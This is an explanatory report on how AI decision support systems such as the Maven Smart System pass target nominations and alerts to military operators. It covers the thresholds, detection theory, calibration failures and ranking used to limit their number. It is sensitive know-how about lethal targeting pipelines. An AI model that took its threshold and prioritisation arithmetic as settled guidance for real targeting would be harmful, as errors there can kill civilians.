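# Limiting how many AI alerts and targets reach military operators

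## How AI outputs reach military operators, and where their number can be limited

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into analyses, alerts or recommendations that people use to make decisions. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, watch for incoming missiles, plan supplies and keep commanders informed. Much of their output is background information, such as a map layer or a summary of the day's reports. An *actionable output* requires someone to make a decision. It can be an alert, a recommended action or a *target nomination*, which is a proposal to consider a particular object or person for attack. The *operator* is the person who receives the output and accepts, rejects or investigates it.

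AI software can generate alerts and targets faster than people can check them, so someone decides, deliberately or by default, how many reach an operator.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no single clear definition of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) in the literature and identify such systems by six functions. The software ingests data into a common store, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other users, and connects directly to existing military systems. The second function produces the actionable outputs. Automation also matters because it shortens the time between an operator's approval and its consequences.

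### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform for intelligence and targeting. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are broadly similar systems. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by searching drone video for objects. The data company Palantir builds the software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a single map-based screen that combines many streams of intelligence. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

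Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and each possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. In the same program, the user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, explains that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets in the imagery. The Maven Smart System (MSS) can be confused with NGA Maven, an imagery-analysis tool of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), but Breaking Defense (2025) distinguishes the two.

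Every US combatant command has licences for MSS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Only some users review targets. Marines also file routine situation reports through a Maven application, so the user count is a poor measure of how many trained people are available to check a nomination.

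### From sensor to operator

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked under trees. This example and its numbers are illustrative. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) leaves out the technical details of the Maven Smart System (MSS) because the system is in operational use, so the middle steps below follow the usual design of detection software, with Maven's known features where they apply.

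The path begins with *sensor data*. A commander can reduce the number of outputs before any model runs by choosing which areas to watch, which feeds to connect and which kinds of object to look for. MSS lets users choose which algorithms to apply to the data. Objects missed at this step are hard to identify afterwards, because the software keeps no record of objects it never looked for. Militaries missed even more before AI, and one that switches its detection software off will also see very little. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

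A computer-vision model next examines each frame, draws a box around the launcher and attaches a *score*, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely the image matches what the model learned to label as a launcher. Scoring doesn't remove any outputs, but a better model gives fewer high scores to the wrong objects, so retraining can reduce the number of outputs without losing true ones. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms performed badly with snow and tanks, and according to Bateman and Manson the American team had its contractors retrain them overnight.

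The *threshold* is the score an output must reach before the system shows it. At a threshold of 0.7 the launcher appears on the screen, and at 0.9 it does not. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce the number of outputs, but it removes some true detections along with the false ones. Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, showed analysts too many outputs. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounts that the algorithms assessed every still of the video separately, so that boxes flickered on and off, and that they were "picking up everything". The analysts soon stopped using them. After someone who knew the analysts' work helped to tune the display, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. This is a second-hand account of one deployment, but it suggests that too many outputs can lead operators to ignore the whole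 system, and that withholding outputs to prevent this may hide something no person would have noticed.

The next step is *merging duplicates*. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video holds 1,800 stills of the same launcher, and a satellite image and an intercepted radio signal may also point to it. Software that links these records turns 1,802 detections into one output. This step can reduce the number of outputs more than any other, and it loses almost no information as long as the software links the right records. If it merges two launchers that stand side by side, the operator's list shows only one. If it fails to link two views of one launcher, the operator may see two targets, or may mistake the second view for independent confirmation of the first.

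The software then ranks the remaining outputs, a step called *prioritisation*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a system for an officer who directs a corps's artillery and missiles. It reports likely threats, passes on their priority and suggests which units could engage them. Ranking does not withhold any outputs by itself, but operators who are too busy to open them all will miss the lowest-ranked ones.

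Ranked outputs wait in a *queue*. A commander can limit them there with a *cap*, a fixed maximum number per operator, team or period, or with *pacing*, which controls when the system releases outputs so that they do not arrive faster than people can check them. Routing can also lower the number each person sees, without lowering the total. MSS, for example, can adapt its screens and data to a user's role and clearance. However, the launcher may drive away while an output waits in the queue.

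The *operator* looks at the box and the supporting data and decides whether to accept the item. This step reduces the number of alerts and targets only if operators reject some of them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. This is one man's experience, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

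The last stage is *approval* by the chain of command, when commanders can still say no. Once a human approves, MSS automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery. In the Army exercises that shaped MSS, as Probasco describes them, soldiers and developers practise the whole sequence: find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, prioritise them, assign them to firing units, and fire.

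The last step before an air strike limits how many targets can be struck. The joint air tasking cycle, which matches targets to aircraft, takes 72 hours and handles hundreds of targets at a time, and planners reserve only a few aircraft for unexpected targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten that cycle. Even with the current cycle, a shortage of aircraft limits strikes but does little to reduce the workload of people earlier in the process, who have already checked the target nominations by the time the aircraft run out.

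### What can go wrong at the screen

There are four possible outcomes for any object, depending on whether it really is a threat or a valid target and whether an output about it reached the operator.

| | An output reaches the operator | No output reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat or valid target** | Correct output | Missed detection |
| **Something else** | False alarm | Correct silence |

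A *false alarm* is an output about something that is not what the system says it is. A *missed detection* is a real threat or valid target for which no output reached the operator. Two ratios follow:

- *Coverage* is the share of real threats or valid targets for which an output reaches the operator: correct outputs ÷ (correct outputs + missed detections).
- *Precision* is the share of displayed outputs that are correct: correct outputs ÷ (correct outputs + false alarms).

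Suppose an area has 100 launchers, and the system displays 120 outputs, of which 80 are right. Coverage is 80 per cent and precision is 67 per cent, with 20 missed detections and 40 false alarms. If a stricter setting displays only 60 outputs, of which 54 are right, precision rises to 90 per cent and coverage drops to 54 per cent. The operator has half as many outputs to check and can trust them more, but 26 launchers that used to appear no longer do.

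A launcher that the operator is never shown counts as a missed detection, whether the model failed to detect it, the threshold filtered it out, or a cap held it at the bottom of the queue. Missed detections are a subset of *withheld outputs*, which are everything the system produced or could have produced but did not show. In the illustration, the stricter setting withholds 60 outputs, and 34 of those are false alarms that the operator is better off without.

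A target nomination also has to meet a higher standard than a label to count as correct. A model may correctly label an object as a truck without establishing whether anyone may lawfully attack it. Camera images can help answer that question but often cannot settle it, so people who treat a model's accuracy at recognising objects as the precision of its nominations will overestimate that precision.

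### Warnings, nominations and protective alerts

False alarms and missed detections affect different people depending on the kind of output, so a limit that suits one kind can be dangerous for another.

A warning of incoming attack loses its value within minutes, sometimes seconds, and if it never appears, the operator's own side is hit. A false alarm wastes an interceptor or sends people to the shelters, and after repeated false alarms people stop taking shelter. Some filtering is therefore unavoidable, but a cap makes little sense, because a limit of twenty warnings in a raid of thirty missiles leaves ten missiles unannounced. Merging the radars' reports is much safer, because each missile then produces one warning instead of one per radar. When even the merged warnings arrive too fast for people to react, militaries can use automatic engagement. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air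 defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on.

Most target nominations can wait. The 72-hour air tasking cycle depends on targets such as ammunition depots staying where they are. Delay usually does little harm, while a mistaken nomination can kill whoever is at the marked location, so nominations are the obvious candidates for strict thresholds, caps and pacing. A launcher hidden under trees is a harder case because it may fire within the hour and move on. For the troops within its range, withholding the nomination is close to withholding a warning.

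A protective alert warns the operator that civilians, or a protected site such as a hospital, are close to a proposed target, which is a reason to hold fire. A false alert can delay or prevent a strike, while a missing one may lead to the deaths of people the operator never knew were there. According to CSIS, MSS shows the location of civilian populations on the same screen as the targets. A cap that counted every output alike could let a target nomination through while holding back the alert that gave the best reason to reject it. Attaching each alert to the nomination it concerns, and exempting alerts from any cap, avoids this. But in a dense city nearly every nomination would carry an alert that civilians are nearby, and operators would learn little from it unless it also showed how many there were and how close.

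### What the throughput figures count

The public figures on Maven's output measure different things. GZERO Media reports, citing Manson, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models and 5,000 a day with them. These figures describe capacity and don't show how many of those targets the software nominated, how many a person checked, or how many were attacked. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book for a fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The fivefold gain fits the jump from 1,000 to 5,000, but this is weak confirmation because both claims come through Manson.

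The figure of 5,000 targets a day also appears in an earlier report, *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report covers the targeting team of the XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed MSS through its exercises. The team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and its officials told GAO they believed that advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000 a day in the future, about ninety times as many. Manson's 5,000 does not show that the officials' hope came true, because it describes the capacity of the whole system rather than one team's rate. Central Command told GAO that the volume of targets it can "identify and act on" in 24 hours had risen tenfold, a measure that combines finding targets with acting on them.

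The number of targets struck is another separate count. In the 2026 war with Iran, Pentagon officials reported more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. None of these figures is the number of nominations shown to operators, which is what a limit would restrict.

Targeting staffs, meanwhile, have shrunk. Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this in exercises rather than in war, and the comparison of efficiency does not include an error rate. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer in 2026 that before such tools, 97 per cent of the time went on assembling data and 3 per cent on analysing it.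 If that rough split applied to the 2003 cell, its analysis amounted to the work of about 60 full-time staff. Software would then have replaced mostly clerical work, but the human time available for judgement would still have fallen by two thirds, even if the 20 people did nothing but analyse.

The Army's ambition goes further. Its leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. Probasco gives that goal separately from the 20-person cell, so putting the two together is an illustration:

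20 people × 3,600 seconds = 72,000 seconds of attention an hour

72,000 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

Operators have 72 seconds per case only if everyone decides cases continuously, without breaks, conversation or other duties, and one person settles each case alone. If two people must look at each case, the time falls to 36 seconds. Dismissing some cases quickly would leave more time for the hard ones, but every false alarm that reaches the queue still takes some of the available time.

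### The positions

Supporters of thresholds would show operators only the outputs that the system is sufficiently sure of, and set the required score according to how much harm each kind of error does. Supporters of ranking would withhold little and put the most important outputs first, so that operators spend the time they have on the cases that need it. Supporters of caps and pacing would limit the flow to *review capacity*, the number of outputs that the available operators can check properly in a given time. Some opponents of numerical limits would instead increase that capacity with more reviewers and better checking tools, because a cap can hide a real threat as easily as a false one. Others think a quota slows the wrong uses of AI without stopping them, and would forbid AI to nominate certain kinds of target at all.

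## How certain the system must be: setting a threshold

Supporters of thresholds argue that a limit on outputs should withhold those most likely to be wrong. An operator who receives 600 outputs but has time for only 100 will leave most of them unopened. If the software's scores help distinguish real threats from false ones, the lowest-scoring outputs are the least likely to be real threats. Hiding them therefore loses fewer threats than a cap that ignores scores and saves the same amount of checking time. Engineers developed the theory behind this argument in the 1950s for electronic receivers.

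### Hits, false alarms and the trade between them

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is only noise or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception, and David Green and John Swets, who wrote *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, extended it into a general theory of how people detect sights and sounds (Acoustics Today, 2021).

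Signal detection theory describes a detector by two overlapping distributions of scores. Suppose a model scores every object in an area for its resemblance to a rocket launcher. The launchers' scores vary, because some launchers are in the open and others are under nets, and they form a bell curve. The scores of all other objects form a second bell curve with a lower average, but a few lorries and sheds score higher than some launchers. Any threshold in the overlap hides some launchers from operators and shows them some lorries.

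The *hit rate* is the share of real objects that score above the threshold. It equals coverage if no later step withholds anything. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the other objects that score above the threshold. It differs from the share of displayed outputs that are wrong, and people who confuse the two can badly misjudge a system.

*Sensitivity*, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If both curves have the same width,

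d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector with 90 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms has a d' of 1.28 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from zero to 100 per cent. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so fewer false alarms always mean fewer hits. Better sensors or a better model raise d' and lift the whole curve.

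### Which threshold costs least

The theory also gives a rule for choosing the point on the curve. Let q be the probability that an object is real, given its score. Showing an output does harm only if the output is false, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Withholding it does harm only if the object is real, so the expected cost is q × the cost of a missed detection. The system should show the output when withholding would cost more, which is when

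q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed detection

The left-hand side is the odds that the object is real. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before anyone looked at the score, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. Here p is the share of objects that are real, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is for a real object than for any other. Rearranging gives the rule:

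show the output when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed detection)

The rarer the real objects are, the stronger the evidence has to be. The threshold should also rise with the harm a false alarm would do and fall with the harm a miss would do. Under this rule, the same model would have a low threshold for warnings of incoming missiles and a high one for most target nominations.

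The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate, partly because the system's output does not lead directly to a strike. The expected harm of a false nomination is the time spent reviewing it, plus the harm of a mistaken attack multiplied by the chance that the operator and the chain of command approve it. If operators accept nearly everything, that chance is high and the threshold should be raised. Missing a launcher does less harm where another sensor or a patrol is likely to find it anyway.

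### An illustration with 10,000 objects

Suppose an area holds 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers, and the model has a d' of 2.93. At a loose threshold, it flags 90 per cent of the launchers (hits) and 5 per cent of the other objects (false alarms). The operator sees 585 outputs, 90 for launchers and 495 for other objects, so only 15 per cent are correct. The model is still good at telling the two apart, and would score a random launcher higher than a random other object about 98 times in 100. Precision is low because the other objects outnumber the launchers by 99 to 1.

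A strict setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent. The operator sees about 114 outputs, 64 of them launchers, so precision rises to 56 per cent, but missed detections also rise, from 10 to 36. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per output. At that pace, one person would need nearly 12 hours to review the loose list and a little over two to review the strict one.

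The strict setting removes 445 false alarms and 26 launchers, or about 17 false alarms for every launcher lost. It is the better of the two if missing a launcher is less than 17 times as bad as showing a false alarm. The cost rule can also find the best threshold for any given ratio, or work backwards from a threshold to the ratio that would justify it:

| A missed detection, compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio required | Launchers shown | False alarms shown | Launchers missed | Precision |
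|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 times as bad | 1.7 | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 3.8 times as bad | 26 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 56% |
| Equally bad | 99 | 46 | 12 | 54 | 79% |
| One tenth as bad | 990 | 19 | under 1 | 81 | 97% |

A developer who picks the loose setting because a 90 per cent hit rate looks good in a test also treats missing a launcher as 58 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without knowing it. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, points out that people make many such choices when building a decision aid and often leave them unstated, even though they can change the results.

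The share of objects that are real targets, or *base rate*, matters as much as the consequences of errors. Suppose the developer tests the model on 100 launchers and 100 other objects. At the loose setting it flags 90 launchers and 5 other objects, so its precision is 95 per cent. With the same model and threshold, precision in the area of 10,000 objects is 15 per cent. If only 10 of the 10,000 were launchers, it would be below 2 per cent. A commander therefore can't learn much from a contractor's precision figure without knowing how common the targets were in the test.

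### How false alarms change what operators do

False alarms change how operators treat later alerts, but the cost rule assumes that each one does the same harm however many came before it. Meyer, an industrial engineer at Tel Aviv University, distinguished *compliance*, which is acting on an alert when it comes, from *reliance*, which is not checking the raw data when the aid gives no alert. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

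In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots reported on assigned targets, searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets, and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no aid, and another had an audible alert that was always right. The other two had alerts that were 60 per cent reliable. One of these alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

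When the pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure. Under heavy workload, pilots without an aid caught 92 per cent of failures, those with the miss-prone aid 58 per cent, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 42 per cent. After an alert, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4 seconds for pilots with the miss-prone aid. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time watching the gauges and found 61 per cent of the camouflaged targets, compared with 75 per cent for those with the false-alarm-prone aid, although the differences in target detection were only marginally significant. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are only rough.

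A second experiment had far more errors to measure. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials, half of which included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures and gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid announced 8 failures and gave no false alarms.

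Students using the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures with a sensitivity (d') of 2.04, compared with 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 with no aid. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss-prone aid. They also tracked worse even while the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted its silence. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses, although the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

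The false-alarm-prone aid was right in 40 of its 72 alerts, or 56 per cent, the same precision as the strict setting in the illustration. That is much better than 15 per cent, but it may still be low enough to make people slow down and double-check. The delay is dangerous for a pilot with a failing engine, but for someone reviewing target nominations it may mean the check is working as intended. The students rejected 65 per cent of the false alarms, and a commander would want a target reviewer to reject at least that share.

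The experiments also understated the harm that misses would do in a search for targets. The students had one gauge, always in view, and they caught 95 per cent of the failures that the miss-prone aid overlooked. An analyst cannot look through the 9,886 objects that the strict setting leaves off the screen.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested alarm thresholds with people who could not check the alarms themselves. Sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided whether to repair each batch of product without being able to inspect it. Three batches in ten were faulty. With a low threshold, 43 per cent of alarms were correct, compared with 69 per cent with a higher threshold. The higher threshold made the alarm miss more faulty batches, yet the students who used it missed fewer than those using any other system tested. This is the best experimental support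 for strict thresholds, because the gain from people acting on the remaining alerts was larger than the loss of some true ones.

This is probably because people answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be right. Zirk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the share of participants who answered almost every alarm rose from 8 to 90 per cent as precision rose from 50 to 90 per cent. When precision fell below 40 per cent, many more people ignored nearly all of them. In the example of 10,000 objects, operators with this habit would find more launchers using the strict list than the loose one, even though the strict list has 26 fewer launchers on it. They would find 14 if they opened 15 per cent of the loose list at random, and 36 if they opened 56 per cent of the strict list. Real analysts would do better than chance because they can see the images, and military lists are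 unlikely to match a plant where 30 per cent of batches are faulty. The size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown.

### Graded alerts

With a single cut-off, the operator never sees a launcher that scores just below it, while one that scores just above looks the same on the screen as a near-certainty. Graded alerts use several thresholds and tell the operator which of them an output has passed. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a "likelihood alarm display" on people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a signal. The display, which showed how likely a signal was, could improve performance on both tasks and help people divide their attention between them, without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so the study was more a demonstration than a test.

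Zirk and colleagues also tested graded systems in their chemical plant experiment. A four-stage version had a top alarm that was right 88 per cent of the time, a warning that was right half the time, a weaker warning that was right 18 per cent of the time, and a green light. Students were better at telling faulty batches from good ones with this version than with the single low threshold. A three-stage version did not produce this improvement. With the single high threshold, students distinguished the batches as well as they did with the four-stage version and missed fewer faults, so the experiment gives graded alerts only qualified support.

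Graded displays have one advantage in military use that could not be seen in the chemical plant. In the illustration, a graded display could mark the strict setting's 114 outputs as "probable" and the loose list's other 471 as "possible". Only 26 of the "possible" outputs, fewer than 6 per cent, would be launchers, and busy operators would ignore most of the 471. But those 26 launchers would still be on the display for troops who had come under rocket fire and wanted to know where it might be coming from.

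The label "probable" could lead operators to approve nearly every nomination that carries it. In earlier experiments that Zirk and colleagues review, people with three-stage alarms and no way to check them tended to act on nearly every top-level alarm. Operators who did the same with "probable" nominations would approve nearly all 50 false ones. A top band needs much higher precision than 56 per cent before its label is safe, and even then the label does not indicate whether an attack would be lawful.

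### When the scores are wrong

The arithmetic holds only if an output with a given score is as likely to be correct in the field as it was in testing. A detector is well *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is correct, so about 80 per cent of outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used in conditions unlike those they were trained in, reports that calibration often breaks down in such conditions. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary by object type, size or region.

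A change in base rate alone can make a model's confidence scores misleading. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are launchers. A score of 0.95 then means the odds that an object is a launcher are 19 to 1. In an area where one object in a hundred is a launcher, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a 16 per cent chance. A commander who set the threshold at 0.95 might expect one in twenty of the outputs near it to be wrong, but most of them would be.

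The US Air Force has described a more serious failure, in an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in *Defense One*, reports that the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. *Military Times* dates the test to 2021. Simpson gave no sample size, and the angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time. Still, if the program displayed those confidence figures as its scores, a threshold of 0.8 would have removed very few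 of the errors.

The model in that test is old, but newer work on other kinds of images finds the same weakness. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested a network that had learned from two collections of digits, one handwritten and one taken from photographs of house numbers. When the network had to read a third collection, one measure of its calibration error rose from 0.39 to 3.14. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) examined models that combine optical and radar satellite images to map the ground. Some of the strongest gave scores that were too high where cloud hid the surface, although the study's own model stayed close to the correct level. Neither study involved weapons, but cloud is common over battlefields, so the satellite result bears directly on imagery for targeting.

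Changed conditions can also cause a detector to miss real targets. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of street images was tested on a different set. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. An operator can open a false alarm and see that it is wrong, but gets no alert to check when the system misses an object.

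A strict threshold loses more launchers than a loose one when conditions lower their scores. Suppose snow lowers every launcher's score by one standard deviation and leaves other objects' scores unchanged. In the illustration, the loose setting would then show 61 launchers instead of 90, and the strict setting would show 26 instead of 64. The strict list would shrink from 114 outputs to about 76, which operators could easily misread as a sign that the sector is quiet.

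High test scores give little protection against any of this. The standard test for recognising military vehicles in radar images uses pictures of ten vehicles in a single grass field, and networks now get about 99 per cent of it right. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports controls on a newer and more varied collection. A network shown only the background, with the vehicle cut out, still named the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time. When the scene changed, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. A network may therefore give a tank a high score because it recognises the field where the tank was parked, which no longer helps once the tank moves.

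### Recalibration and settings that change with conditions

Supporters of thresholds reply that these faults lie in how militaries maintain the scores, and that militaries can correct them. In *recalibration*, someone checks which outputs from the new conditions were correct and adjusts the scores to match. Large errors show up quickly. If a system gives its outputs a score of 90 per cent but only 25 per cent are right, a check of 20 outputs will find about 5 correct. If the score were accurate, the chance of a result that low would be far less than one in a million. A check of this size would have exposed the failure that Simpson described.

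*Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that the usual correction methods assume a set of labelled examples from the same conditions, and that recalibration without such labels is difficult. Reliable labels can be hard to get, because an operator's "accept" is poor evidence if the operator accepts everything, and in war it may take weeks to learn whether a detection was correct. Some researchers try to build models that don't need labels from the new conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters fine detail out of training images, because changes in conditions mostly affect that detail and networks learn false shortcuts from it. The method improved calibration without data from the new conditions, but the study still describes robust calibration under unforeseen changes as a significant challenge. Finding misses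 also requires checking a sample of what the system withheld, because checking displayed outputs reveals only false alarms.

Recalibration makes a detector's scores better match how often it is right, but it cannot restore information that snow or fog has removed. The second study in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, by Kuzucu and colleagues, found that recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the fog still reduced how well the detector located objects. In the snow illustration, a commander could lower the threshold until the strict list again held 64 launchers, but false alarms would rise from 50 to about 570. Only retraining or a different sensor would avoid this choice between missed launchers and more false alarms, so it mattered that Maven's contractors could retrain its algorithms overnight when they failed in Ukraine.

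Even when the model is working properly, the threshold should change with how common launchers are in the area. Suppose missing a launcher is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Around a known depot where one object in ten is a launcher, the cost rule sets the threshold low enough to show 93 per cent of them. In open country where one object in a thousand is a launcher, the same rule and model show only 46 per cent. A single setting for both places would flood operators with false alarms in open country or hide launchers at the depot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders authorise decision support systems for a particular time, place and context, and prepare their forces to change the software's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. It also recommends regular certification for units, so that someone checks the system's performance after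 its first approval.

Commanders who can adjust a threshold can lower it simply to get more targets, as Israeli forces reportedly did with Lavender. Such a change would be harder to present as a technical adjustment if each setting had a written record of the base rate and of how much worse a miss was judged to be than a false alarm. In the illustration, an officer who moved from the strict setting to the loose one would have to sign a statement that missing a launcher was now 58 times as bad as a false alarm, up from about four times.

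## Ranking outputs and showing the most important first

A threshold hides low-scoring outputs even when an analyst has nothing else to do. Prioritisation keeps every output on the list, and operators work down it as far as their time allows. They might reach the bottom on a quiet night, and when more staff arrive they get further down without anyone changing a setting.

Suppose a system produces 300 candidates in a shift, of which 30 are genuine, and the staff have time to check 50. If they check in random order, they will find about 5 of the genuine candidates, or 17 per cent. If a ranking puts 24 of the genuine candidates in the top 50, they will find 80 per cent with the same number of checks. The staff will miss the other 6, but these stay on the list for anyone who later has the time or a reason to look.

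Ranking also still works under some errors that make a threshold fail. If all of a model's scores are too high, a threshold of 0.8 lets through too many outputs, but the order of the list stays the same. The order goes wrong when conditions affect some objects more than others, as in the snow example.

### How a priority score works

The model's confidence alone would give a poor order, because the easiest objects to recognise are often not the ones that matter most. A priority score usually combines confidence with importance and urgency. One simple version multiplies them:

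priority = confidence × importance × urgency

Confidence is the probability that the output is correct. Importance is how much it would help to act on a correct output, here on a scale from 0 to 10. Urgency is the share of that benefit that would disappear if the check waited another hour. The result estimates what an hour's delay would cost. With illustrative numbers:

| Candidate | Confidence | Importance | Urgency | Priority |
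|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher within range of friendly troops | 0.50 | 8 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Supply lorry on the move | 0.90 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Ammunition depot | 0.95 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The depot is the most important candidate and the most likely to be real, but it ranks last because it will still be there in an hour. The launcher ranks first, although the model gives it only a 50% chance of being real.

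The detection model supplies the confidence used in ranking, and most of the other inputs come from the commander's priorities. Before an operation, US Army staffs write a *high-payoff target list*, which ranks the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan. A separate table of attack guidance states how quickly to strike each kind. Software can convert a target's place on the list into an importance score, and the guidance into an urgency score. If the commander moves air defence radars to the top of the list, every such radar in the queue rises without any new evidence about it. Outsiders can't easily examine the joint doctrine behind these lists. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

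Once a score multiplies confidence by other numbers, errors in confidence matter again. If the launcher's true probability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its priority should be 0.72, which would put it below the lorry. This kind of error is most likely when one list combines outputs from several models, because candidates from an overconfident satellite model will rank above those from a drone model with more conservative scores.

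Computer security teams use similar scores. Analysts in *security operations centres* monitor an organisation's networks for intrusions and receive far more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of software that screens these alerts. A common design combines the alert's severity and confidence with the importance of the affected computer, the user's recent behaviour and reports of known attackers. Severity alone is a poor guide, since a moderate alert on a server the whole business depends on may matter more than a severe one on a spare laptop.

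### Shortening the list without judging what is true

Software can also reduce the number of outputs without deciding which are correct, for example by merging duplicates from repeated views of the same object.

*Grouping* links different objects or events that belong together. An intruder might send a fraudulent email, steal a password, move to another computer and copy files, and each step sets off an alert in a different tool. Software that joins these alerts into one incident can replace hundreds of entries with one, and it shows the analyst a pattern that no single alert reveals. DeepCASE, a system included in a review by Ndichu and colleagues, groups similar sequences of events so analysts can label a whole group at once. Its developers reported that it cut workload by 90 per cent on data from real organisations.

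In a targeting cell, software might group a radar, three launchers and a command vehicle in the same wood as one air defence battery. The operator can investigate all five together, using the same images and background reports. Approving them together is riskier, because the operator would also approve a farm vehicle that the software had wrongly added to the group. Grouping is safest when the operator still decides on each object separately.

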